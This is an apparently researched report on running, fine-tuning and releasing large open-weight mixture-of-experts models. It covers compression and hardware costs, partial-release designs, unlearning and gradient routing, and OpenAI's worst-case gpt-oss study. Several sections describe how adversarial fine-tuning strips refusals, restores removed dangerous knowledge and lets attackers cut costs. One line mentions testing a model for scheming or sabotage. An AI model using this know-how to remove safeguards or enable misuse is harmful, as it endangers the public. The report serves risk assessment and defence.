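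A different token often does no harm, because many sentences have several good continuations. Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, tested Ornith-1.5-122B, an open reasoning model, on 120 easy and medium programming problems. The model solved 110 at 4 bits and 107 at 2 bits. Errors have more chances to build up in longer and harder tasks, so the loss there may be larger.

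Users can also delete experts, but deleting the ones the router picks least often works badly. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) proposed a better criterion. For every token an expert processes, the method multiplies the size of the expert's output by its gate, the weight the router gives that expert. It then averages these products and deletes the experts with the lowest averages. The paper tested both this criterion and the router's selection frequency on Kimi K2.

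| Test | Kimi K2 with all its experts | Half the experts, chosen by REAP | Half the experts, chosen by frequency of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.1% | 62.4% | 5.6% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 55.4% | 57.6% | 0% |
| Using tools over several turns | 35.5% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0% | 64.3% | 43.9% |

REAP preserved coding ability because the researchers measured the experts partly on text about code. When they measured other models' experts on general web text, coding accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) found a similar trade-off after halving the experts of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model. One coding score was essentially unchanged and another fell from 77.2 to 72.8 per cent, but the model became much worse at predicting general conversation. The best criterion for choosing experts differed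 between the study's two model families.

Quantization is usually a better choice than deleting experts. Jha found that, at equal memory, it did at least as well whenever 3 or more bits per weight would fit. Very deep cuts can also break a model in unexpected ways. At 2 bits and with only a quarter of its experts, Ornith solved 71 of the 120 problems instead of 107, and on 44 problems it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

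A third option, offloading, keeps most experts in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than memory on the chip but slower to read. This suits sparse models because each token needs only a few experts. In *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*, SlavikF ran a 3-bit version of GLM-5.2, which is the same size as GLM-5.3, with one gaming graphics card and 384 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and got 4.2 tokens per second. A dense model of that size would read about 19 times as many weights for each token, which might take several seconds.

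That is still very slow for reasoning models. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 generates about 50,000 tokens per task at high effort on Z.ai's private coding benchmark. The table shows how long it would take to generate that many tokens. The hosted speed comes from Z.ai's model card, and the Mac speed comes from an Unsloth demonstration.

| Set-up | Model | Tokens per second | Time for 50,000 tokens |
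|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | GLM-5.3 | 115 | 7 minutes |
| Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory | GLM-5.2 at 1 bit | 21.6 | 39 minutes |
| PC with one graphics card and 384 GB of memory | GLM-5.2 at 3 bits | 4.2 | 3.3 hours |

The PC also read its prompt at only 15 tokens per second, so it would need almost two hours to read 100,000 tokens of code before it began to answer.

### Fine-tuning a sparse model

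Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Training commonly requires about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, its latest adjustment, and running averages that steady the training. GLM-5.3 would need about 12 terabytes, or six B300 servers, before counting the memory needed to process the training text. Kimi K3 would need about 45 terabytes, or 20 servers. A dense model with 40 billion parameters does as much arithmetic per token as GLM-5.3 but would need only 0.64 terabytes, which fits in one server.

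Most people therefore train adapters. They leave the original weights unchanged, add a pair of small matrices beside each large one, and train only the small ones. The machine still has to hold the whole model, but it doesn't have to store gradients and optimizer state for the original weights. Adapters also avoid a problem with Kimi K3's published 4-bit weights, which are too coarse to represent the small changes that training makes.

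Sparsity makes a model harder to fine-tune, even with enough memory. In a dense model, every weight learns from every token of the new data. In GLM-5.3, a dataset of one million tokens would give the average expert only about 31,000, and in Kimi K3 about 18,000. A dataset on a narrow subject may also send most of its tokens to a few experts and leave the others almost untouched. Training the router could upset the balance between experts that the developer established, but if the router is frozen, new material goes to whichever experts the original router picks.

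Reinforcement learning adds another complication because developers usually generate the model's attempts with one program and train on them with another. A tiny rounding difference between the two can make the router select a different expert, so the training program adjusts weights that did not produce the answer. A small team would have trouble matching Z.ai, which uses separate programs for the two jobs and, according to SemiAnalysis, kept the probabilities they calculate in agreement to about one part in ten million.

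Adapters trained on modest hardware can still improve a reduced model. Jha trained small corrections for the remaining experts of the reduced Ornith model in under six hours on one machine with 119 gigabytes of memory. With these corrections and two restored experts per layer, the model solved 116 of 130 new problems, compared with 104 without them. The result was weaker on Laguna-S-2.1, another open model, where the repaired version solved 57 problems and the complete model solved 119. In both cases the training recovered lost skill, which may be easier than teaching a new one.

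Few people seem to publish fine-tuned versions of the largest models. GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page listed 37 quantized versions and only three fine-tuned ones, in a month when the model was downloaded 410,074 times. The count excludes versions that companies or attackers keep private, but it fits the view that shrinking a model is much easier than retraining it.

### Who can use the largest models

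Cloud companies, governments and large firms can run Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 directly. Featherless, which sells hosted access and so has reason to stress the expense, compares its service with buying $740,000 of hardware. According to Nvidia, a B300 server draws 14.5 kilowatts, several times what an ordinary household circuit can supply. The vLLM guide for Kimi K3 recommends more than one server for real traffic.

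Many more organisations can afford to rent. SemiAnalysis lists a retail price of $4.25 per chip-hour on its GLM-5.3 page, at which one B300 server costs $34 an hour, or about $25,000 a month. A university group could afford that for a short project. For steady use of the smaller GLM-5.2, Featherless describes a dedicated service on four AMD chips for $7,592 a month.

Most people use these models through hosts that serve many customers, or choose a smaller model. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that on a Vercel service that passes requests to many models, the share of tokens going to open-weight models rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. Customers of these hosts benefit from open weights because hosts compete on price, but the host still controls the model.

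### Size as a barrier to misuse

Tse and colleagues argue in their framework that the largest open models can be misused mainly by well-resourced actors, because models of that size take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, benefits from the argument, but the hardware figures partly support it.

The barrier is highest for long tasks on private machines. In the UK AI Security Institute's test on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At its measured speed, the PC that ran GLM-5.2 would need about 76 days to read that many tokens and about nine months to write them. Storing repeated input would save some of the reading time, but an attacker would probably rent faster machines instead. The same PC could write a 1,000-token answer to a short dangerous question in about four minutes,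 so a model's size does little to stop someone who only wants information.

Renting hardware lowers the barrier further. A B300 server costs about $820 a day at retail prices, so the six servers needed to fine-tune all of GLM-5.3 would cost about $4,900 a day. A small criminal group could afford that, so expertise matters more than money. The user who ran Kimi K3 on H200s had to abandon one serving program because of a memory bug and work around two other faults, but then posted the working scripts, which made the job easier for the next person.

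Only one skilled group has to do the difficult work. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a maliciously fine-tuned version can spread to many users. An adapter makes this easier because people who already have the model need only the adapter file, which was about 1.2 gigabytes in Jha's first experiment. They still need somewhere to run the model. A host that checks its customers could refuse to run the altered model, but a careless or criminal host could offer it to people with no hardware or skill.

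Compressing a model probably preserves some dangerous skills better than others. Lasby's and Jha's results suggest that a user can delete half of a model's experts and keep most of its coding ability, a skill close to what hacking requires. The same cuts damaged general knowledge, so the smaller model might be less useful for biology. Neither study tested dangerous skills, and a user who cared about biology would choose different experts to keep.

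It is less clear that hardware is getting cheaper. An eight-chip server's memory doubled to 2.3 terabytes between the H200 and the B300, but the next generation, Rubin, has the same amount in Nvidia's preliminary specification. SemiAnalysis listed the retail price of a B300 chip-hour as $3.00 with the August tests and $4.25 with those that ran to December. Smaller models are a more reliable source of savings. K2-Horizon, for example, is among the strongest open-weight models at coding and has half as many parameters as GLM-5.3. A developer can reasonably expect size to keep amateurs from running its newest model well for a while, but the weights will still be public after smaller models have caught up.

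## Publishing only part of a network

A developer can publish some of a network's layers or experts and keep the rest private. It can also publish all the weights in a form that works fully only on approved hardware or with a secret key. These designs are meant to give outsiders some of the benefits of an open-weight model while the developer keeps control of a dangerous or valuable part. Most are still at the research stage. The most advanced divides a model by experts. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit behind OLMo, published such a model in 2025, though it has only about a twentieth as many parameters as GLM-5.3.

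| Design | What the user gets | What the developer keeps | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split deployment | Some of the layers | The other layers | Research, mainly on small devices and user privacy |
| Hardware locking | Weights that work properly only on approved chips | The power to approve chips | Prototypes that are not secure on their own |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted weights | The ability to encrypt inputs | Tests at 8 billion parameters, but with encrypted inputs and readable weights |
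| Secret key | All the weights | A short key that unlocks extra skills | Tests at up to 650 million parameters |
| Separately trained experts | A chosen set of experts | The other experts | A published model with 37 billion parameters |
| Removable knowledge | A model without certain experts or modules | The removed parts | Tests on existing models, including one with 35 billion parameters |

Casper and colleagues discuss the first three designs as possible steps in a staged release. A developer could use one to see what people do with a model before publishing all of it. None of the three is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently.

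### Splitting a model between user and developer

In split deployment, the user's machine holds some of the layers and the developer's server holds the others. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which the user's machine turns the prompt's tokens into vectors, runs them through the first few layers and sends the results to the server. The server runs the remaining layers to predict the next token and sends that token back. The user's machine then runs the new token through the first layers, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

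The server never receives the text of the prompt, although the vectors can leak information about it. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes a three-part version, in which the user's machine holds both the first and last layers. This gives the user more privacy, but the developer could not read the prompt or the answer to screen for misuse. Both versions let users fine-tune their own layers, and the server sends back the gradients they need.

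The main practical drawback is delay, because every new token requires an exchange between the two machines. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 50 seconds longer. GLM-5.3 generates 50,000 tokens for a hard coding task, so the exchanges alone would take about 42 minutes, compared with about seven minutes for the whole task on Z.ai's hosted service. Each message is small, about 12 kilobytes for a vector of 6,144 numbers as in GLM-5, so a faster connection would help only if it reduced the time per exchange. Casper and colleagues call for designs that need fewer exchanges. Speculative decoding might help if the user's machine guessed several tokens and the server checked them together.

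Large sparse models are also awkward to split because each layer is so big. At 8 bits per weight, one mixture-of-experts layer of GLM-5 takes up nearly 10 gigabytes. An 80-gigabyte chip could hold the three dense layers and about seven of the 75 mixture-of-experts layers. The developer would still run more than 90 per cent of the model, so the user would gain little over hosted access and would face extra delay.

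A developer could run a smaller share of the model on its own servers by hiding only a few layers, but nobody knows how well those layers would stay secret. Casper and colleagues report that outsiders can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models. Researchers do not understand well how the difficulty changes with the model's size, the share that is hidden and where the model is split. Most research on split models has tried to protect the user's text from the server rather than keep the server's layers secret.

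### Locked and encrypted weights

Hardware locking ties a model to particular chips. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes soft locks from hard ones. A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on other hardware. For example, the developer can train a model to work well in a number format that few chips support and badly in the common ones. Undoing this takes about as much effort as fine-tuning the model.

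A hard lock scrambles the weights using a fingerprint measured from the approved device, and the device unscrambles them as it runs the model. One fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a chip takes to do a series of additions. Two Nvidia cards, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, gave the same count, so this method can identify a family of chips but not an individual machine.

Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security on its own. They designed the locks against someone who has the model but not the approved hardware, such as a thief. In a public release, the people a developer worries about could buy or rent an approved chip. Casper and colleagues think hardware locking could help safety only in niche applications, partly because it requires specialised, secure hardware that smaller developers may not be able to afford.

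Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt inputs for it. Users would do the heavy computation themselves but would first have to send each input through the developer's API, where the developer could screen it.

According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems could practically handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Researchers have since run much larger ones, though slowly. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an open-source system for running Meta's Llama 3 on encrypted inputs, and used it to process a 128-token input with an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 chip. It was 4.51 times as fast as an earlier method that took 1,651.9 seconds, so it needed about six minutes. *Cachemir* (2026) also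 used an 8-billion-parameter model.

But these systems protect the user's input from a server that can read the weights. Encrypting the weights as well would add work. A mixture-of-experts model might be harder still, because a machine can't skip the unused experts if it can't read the router's scores. If it had to run all of them, the model would lose the main advantage of sparsity.

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, instead publish every weight. In their Tiered Language Models, a secret key lists pairs of attention heads and pairs of neurons to swap between layers. The swaps affect about 5 per cent of the parameters. The download works as an ordinary model, and applying the key gives it extra skills or knowledge. Developers have to train for both arrangements from the start, which adds about 5 per cent to the computation if they train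 the keyed version at every twentieth step.

In one test, a model with 180 million parameters learned 400 invented biographies in its keyed arrangement. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it. After fine-tuning on half of the biographies, the public version still recalled none of the other half. Applying part of the key revealed almost nothing until more than 90 per cent of the key was correct.

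This test suits the method, because learning one invented biography does not help a model guess another. A skill such as hacking is different. Someone who trains the public version on related material will teach it some of the skill, whether or not the hidden version helps. El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of security, and they found that the affected weights are partly recognisable. The key is also easy to leak, because it would take up only about 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. After a leak, a developer could not change the key to copies that people had already downloaded.

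### FlexOlmo

Ai2 built FlexOlmo for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each organisation trains its own expert, and anyone who runs the combined model can include that expert or leave it out. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe how they made it:

1. They trained a dense model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of public text.
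2. For each private dataset, they copied the model's feed-forward blocks to make a new expert. They trained the copy on 50 billion tokens of that data, next to the original blocks, which stayed frozen along with the attention layers.
3. They gave each expert its own row in the router, starting from the average of vectors that represent documents in its dataset, and trained the row together with the expert.
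4. They put the experts side by side in one model and stacked their rows to form the router.

Each expert is trained alongside the same frozen public blocks, so the experts also work fairly well with each other when first combined. In a smaller version with four experts, skipping this preparation reduced the average test score from 46.7 to 38.8.

FlexOlmo has eight experts per layer. One is public, and the other seven are for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts, using datasets that stood in for private ones. The model has 37 billion parameters and uses four experts for each token, or 20 billion parameters in total. The four unused experts hold the other 17 billion, so each expert has about 4.3 billion across all the layers.

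On 31 tasks, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. (Shi and colleagues describe the average gain as 41 per cent, but these scores give 24 per cent.) Most of the gain came from subjects in the added data. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and coding from 1.1 to 17.2. In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo, which keeps the datasets apart, scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

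When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. This removal is more dependable than most because the news data never affected any other expert. Publishing an expert can still expose some of its training data. With the mathematics expert included, the researchers could get the model to reproduce 0.7 per cent of sampled training documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model never trained on them. They recommend that anyone with sensitive data use extra privacy protection during training.

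A developer could use the same design to keep dangerous knowledge out of a public release by training a virology expert separately and withholding it. The public training text would have to contain little virology, since the public expert learns whatever is in it. Outsiders with enough suitable data could also train a replacement expert. Shi and colleagues did not test the design for this purpose.

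### Leaving experts out of an ordinary model

Most published models were not trained this way. Their experts do not correspond to subjects, so developers probably can't make these models safe just by leaving out some of the experts.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tested how well a group of experts works without the others. They trained an ordinary model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, kept only the experts most relevant to a subject, and tested the reduced model on that subject. Its score fell by about 10 percentage points with a quarter of the experts left, and by about 15 with an eighth. Experts that had seemed less relevant to a subject evidently held much of what the model needed for it.

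They then trained a second model, EMO, with one change to the routing. The router had to select experts for all the tokens in a document from the same limited pool, which could differ between documents. Groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as mathematics or health, although nobody had labelled the documents. EMO lost only about 1 point when it kept a quarter of its experts, and 3 when it kept an eighth. The complete model was roughly as good as the ordinary one, though it scored 12.0 instead of 13.9 on a set of school mathematics problems.

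EMO makes it easier to publish a small model for one subject. Publishing everything except one subject is harder, because the remaining experts must have almost no capability in that subject. The experiments with EMO measured how well a chosen group of experts performed on a subject, but did not measure how much capability the other experts had in it.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives more direct evidence. It used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Removing eight randomly chosen original experts per layer from a version of the open model Intern-S2 lowered its biology score only from 79.4 to 78.9 per cent.

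Choosing which experts to leave out more carefully would presumably work better, but the experts that process the most biology text tend to be general-purpose ones that process a lot of every other kind of text too. Some of the knowledge is also in the attention layers and shared experts, which a developer can't leave out. The developer would also have to retest the reduced model's refusals, because safety behaviour can depend on a small number of experts.

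### Confining knowledge during training

A developer can train a network to collect dangerous knowledge in one part, then delete that part. In this method, called gradient routing, a passage about viruses, for example, mainly adjusts a reserved set of weights rather than weights throughout the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this on a model with 700 million parameters, using 20 words and word parts such as "virus" and "genome" to trigger the routing. After the researchers deleted the reserved part and retrained the model on some virology text, its loss was 0.182 higher on biology relevant to weapons but only 0.032 higher on general educational text.

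Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Text labelled as dangerous can change only the reserved weights. The training software switches these weights off for some of the harmless text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with uncertain labels trains the whole network.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and treated biology as the subject to remove. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by 5 or 6 per cent. After deleting the reserved part, they measured how much biology text it took to retrain the model to match one that had never had anything removed.

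| How the researchers removed biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| RMU, which disrupts a finished model's processing of the subject | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles before training | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking was thus about as durable as strict data filtering, and it has two advantages. The developer keeps the complete model and can offer it to vetted researchers. Labelling mistakes also do less harm, because once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject also changes mostly those weights. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model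 trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer. The resulting network resembles a mixture-of-experts model but has no router, because the developer decides which modules to switch on. One model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After a single training run, the researchers could switch on any combination of these modules, whereas data filtering would need a separate run for each combination.

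GRAM also removed knowledge more thoroughly than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. With a subject's module switched off, the model predicted text on that subject about as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 per cent of its training. Filtered models did about as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85 per cent. In tests with fully labelled data, both methods removed knowledge more thoroughly as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

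Roland and colleagues mention that a developer could delete the dangerous modules before an open-weight release. However, they tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than a determined adversary could collect. They also don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the largest experiments with gradient routing, on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but these target unwanted behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge.

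### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Gradient masking and GRAM require a developer to train its model from scratch. Jin and colleagues instead start with a finished mixture-of-experts model. Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer. These begin as copies of the experts that the model uses more for dangerous text than for general text. Further training updates only the new experts on dangerous text and only the old ones on general text, and the router learns to send each kind of text to the right group. The developer then deletes the new experts.

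Deletion alone lowered the biology test score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, only from 83.2 to 62.9 per cent. The researchers therefore also applied a light version of RMU to the remaining experts, which reduced the score to 32.4. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.4 to 77.2. Much of that loss was in biology and health subjects. The paper's summary gives a loss of less than 3 points, but that figure compares the model with and without the new experts, after the other changes.

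Later fine-tuning restored some of the knowledge, and how much depended on when the fine-tuning took place. The table gives biology scores after ordinary instruction training on 250 million tokens, from which the researchers had removed life-science material.

| Model | Original | After REX | Fine-tuned before the experts are deleted | Fine-tuned after the experts are deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
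| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the better results, which apply when the developer does its own post-training with the new experts in place and deletes them just before release. During that training, the new experts absorb much of what the model relearns. Someone who downloads the model doesn't have those experts, so the last column is a better guide to what happens after publication. For Qwen3.5, fine-tuning restored about 60 per cent of the lost score, even though the training text contained no life-science material. Much of the knowledge must have remained in the rest of the network.

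REX still lasted longer than RMU alone, after which Qwen3.5's score rose back to 78.3 per cent. The cybersecurity results were also more stable. Qwen3.5 scored 57.6 per cent originally, 28.2 after REX and 35.9 after someone fine-tuned the reduced model. But the original score was much lower, and WMDP tests what a model knows about hacking, not whether it can carry out an attack. Before relying on REX for a public release, a developer would need to fine-tune the reduced model directly on dangerous material and measure how quickly the missing skill returned.

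## Testing a model and deciding whether to publish its weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so before publishing them a developer has to judge what other people could turn the model into. The refusals it learned in post-training are a poor guide to this, since fine-tuning can remove them. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested the risk by training a version of it in dangerous skills. Few developers have reported similar tests, and the law mostly requires transparency.

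### How long trained-in safeguards last

Someone who downloads a model can run it without the host's filters and account checks, so the only safeguards left are those in the weights. Casper and colleagues reviewed attempts to make these safeguards last. Ordinary safety training usually fails within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and so do "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge. A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples. Independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

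Inventors of these methods often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Several hundred training steps can involve a similar number, since 300 steps with 32 examples in each batch use 9,600 examples. Who did the testing matters more than the unit, because a defence that withstands the attacks its inventors tried can fail against different attacks.

Even resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues point out that this may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they leave open whether attackers would struggle to find suitable training data. Fine-tuning all the weights of a model as large as GLM-5.3 would cost far more.

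*A Few Steps Further* (2026) considers defences against an attacker who wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still fluent and capable. A defence can therefore succeed either by keeping the model from learning harmful answers or by making the model useless if someone tries to train it to give them. Both are hard because the attacker chooses the data, the training method and the number of steps. The defences that survive repeated fine-tuning also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes it less useful to ordinary users.

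People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened safety training. A company that adapts a model for customer service would therefore need to retest the model's refusals.

Filtering the training data has given longer-lasting protection than post-training, at least for biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning dangerous biology as standard post-training methods did. Refusals still deter casual misuse, but testing how often a published model refuses only shows how it responds to people who leave it unaltered.

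### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could turn gpt-oss-120b into. The researchers assumed an attacker with expert knowledge, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's training system on a nearly finished version of the model.

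The researchers first trained a copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. It refused almost nothing afterwards and kept its general abilities. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI also tracks the danger of AI that improves itself, but the researchers left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far from a worrying level.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss's results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of its own closed model o3. It had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was presumably below High too.

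| Biology test | What it measures | Altered gpt-oss against open models | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that experts rarely write down | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | No clear difference | Worse |
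| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in unpublished protocols | Clearly better | Worse |
| Four tests from the non-profit SecureBio | Virology and other biology | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing | About the same |

A published model's score can be misleading. On the Gryphon test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy beat the human experts, who scored about 20 per cent. On ProtocolQA, the altered copy stayed below the expert score of 54 per cent, even though the researchers had trained it to find errors in laboratory protocols. Most of the overall improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using a web browser better.

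Fine-tuning made little difference to hacking ability. The researchers trained a copy of gpt-oss on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and tested it on professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning could not help by removing refusals. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

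Repeated attempts would help an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little biological capability to what open models already offered. They say the results contributed to the decision to publish.

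### Doubts about the result

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the three open-weight models it used for comparison. The comparison therefore made gpt-oss look riskier relative to them than it was, which strengthens the argument that releasing it added little risk. But the study did not measure how dangerous the other models could become with fine-tuning, so the total risk from open models may have been higher than anyone knew.

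The researchers may also have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. Their training data was small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model simple tools and did not try training it on the biological text that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can also keep working on a model for years.

Z.ai's later experience suggests that further training can improve hacking much more than OpenAI found in its gpt-oss study. With post-training alone, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test. Z.ai may have spent far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined could, but a developer should still not assume from the gpt-oss study that its model has little hidden hacking ability.

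METR (2025), an evaluation group that reviewed the method for OpenAI, was most concerned about the standard for judging the results. It noted that o3 was close to OpenAI's High threshold and had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, so the assessment depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far below High the altered model was.

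METR was not fully independent either. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as implemented and considered another partly addressed. The review did improve the study. For example, OpenAI added the training data on faulty laboratory protocols after METR recommended material closer to ProtocolQA.

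Any such test also depends on what kind of attacker the developer assumes. Zhang (2026) proposes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers state the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. OpenAI was fairly clear about skill and money but did not say how long its assumed attacker would keep trying. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

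### A later test, and what most developers report

Thinking Machines, an American company, did a similar study of Inkling, an open-weight model it released under the Apache 2.0 licence on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The altered versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

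This evidence is weaker than OpenAI's because Thinking Machines gives no scores and describes only removing refusals, with no further training in biology or hacking. But four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. The safety group FAR.AI looked for dangerous skills in hacking and weapons, and Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme or sabotage its users' work. Neither found a capability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open models.

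Such tests were rare in 2025. Casper and colleagues looked at organisations that had released general-purpose models that year and chose the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face. They read the documentation for each organisation's most popular model family, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.5.

| Safety measure | Model families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
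| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | None |
| Staged deployment | None |
| Ways to trace copies of the model | None |

The survey covers only what developers reported, so a company might have tested its model after fine-tuning without being counted. Casper and colleagues also did not judge quality, so a developer could count towards the six by writing a sentence or two about its data. They left out the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had published, because anyone who runs a model can switch such filters off.

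The clearest change in 2026 is in staging. GLM-4.5's documentation mentioned none of the five measures, but Z.ai announced that partners would test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and published a comparison with a version trained without those cuts. Two governments assessed Kimi K3 before it could be downloaded. These prominent cases are not a new survey and do not show that the average developer has changed. Worst-case fine-tuning has spread less visibly than staging, and Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 reports no such test.

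### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework for deciding when to release open weights. It asks developers to consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will use the model, and who can oversee them.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users to teams with resources like the developer's.
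- **Enabling capability:** what the model could do to make a particular kind of harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society could prevent the harm or recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year could therefore become acceptable later, for example if software maintainers fix the flaws it could exploit.

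Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones. Developers of closed models can evaluate the service as users will encounter it, but developers of open-weight models have to judge the most that a well-resourced team could get out of the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore say that worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before release. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training, tools or type of release.

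The assessment puts a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Full publication of the weights |
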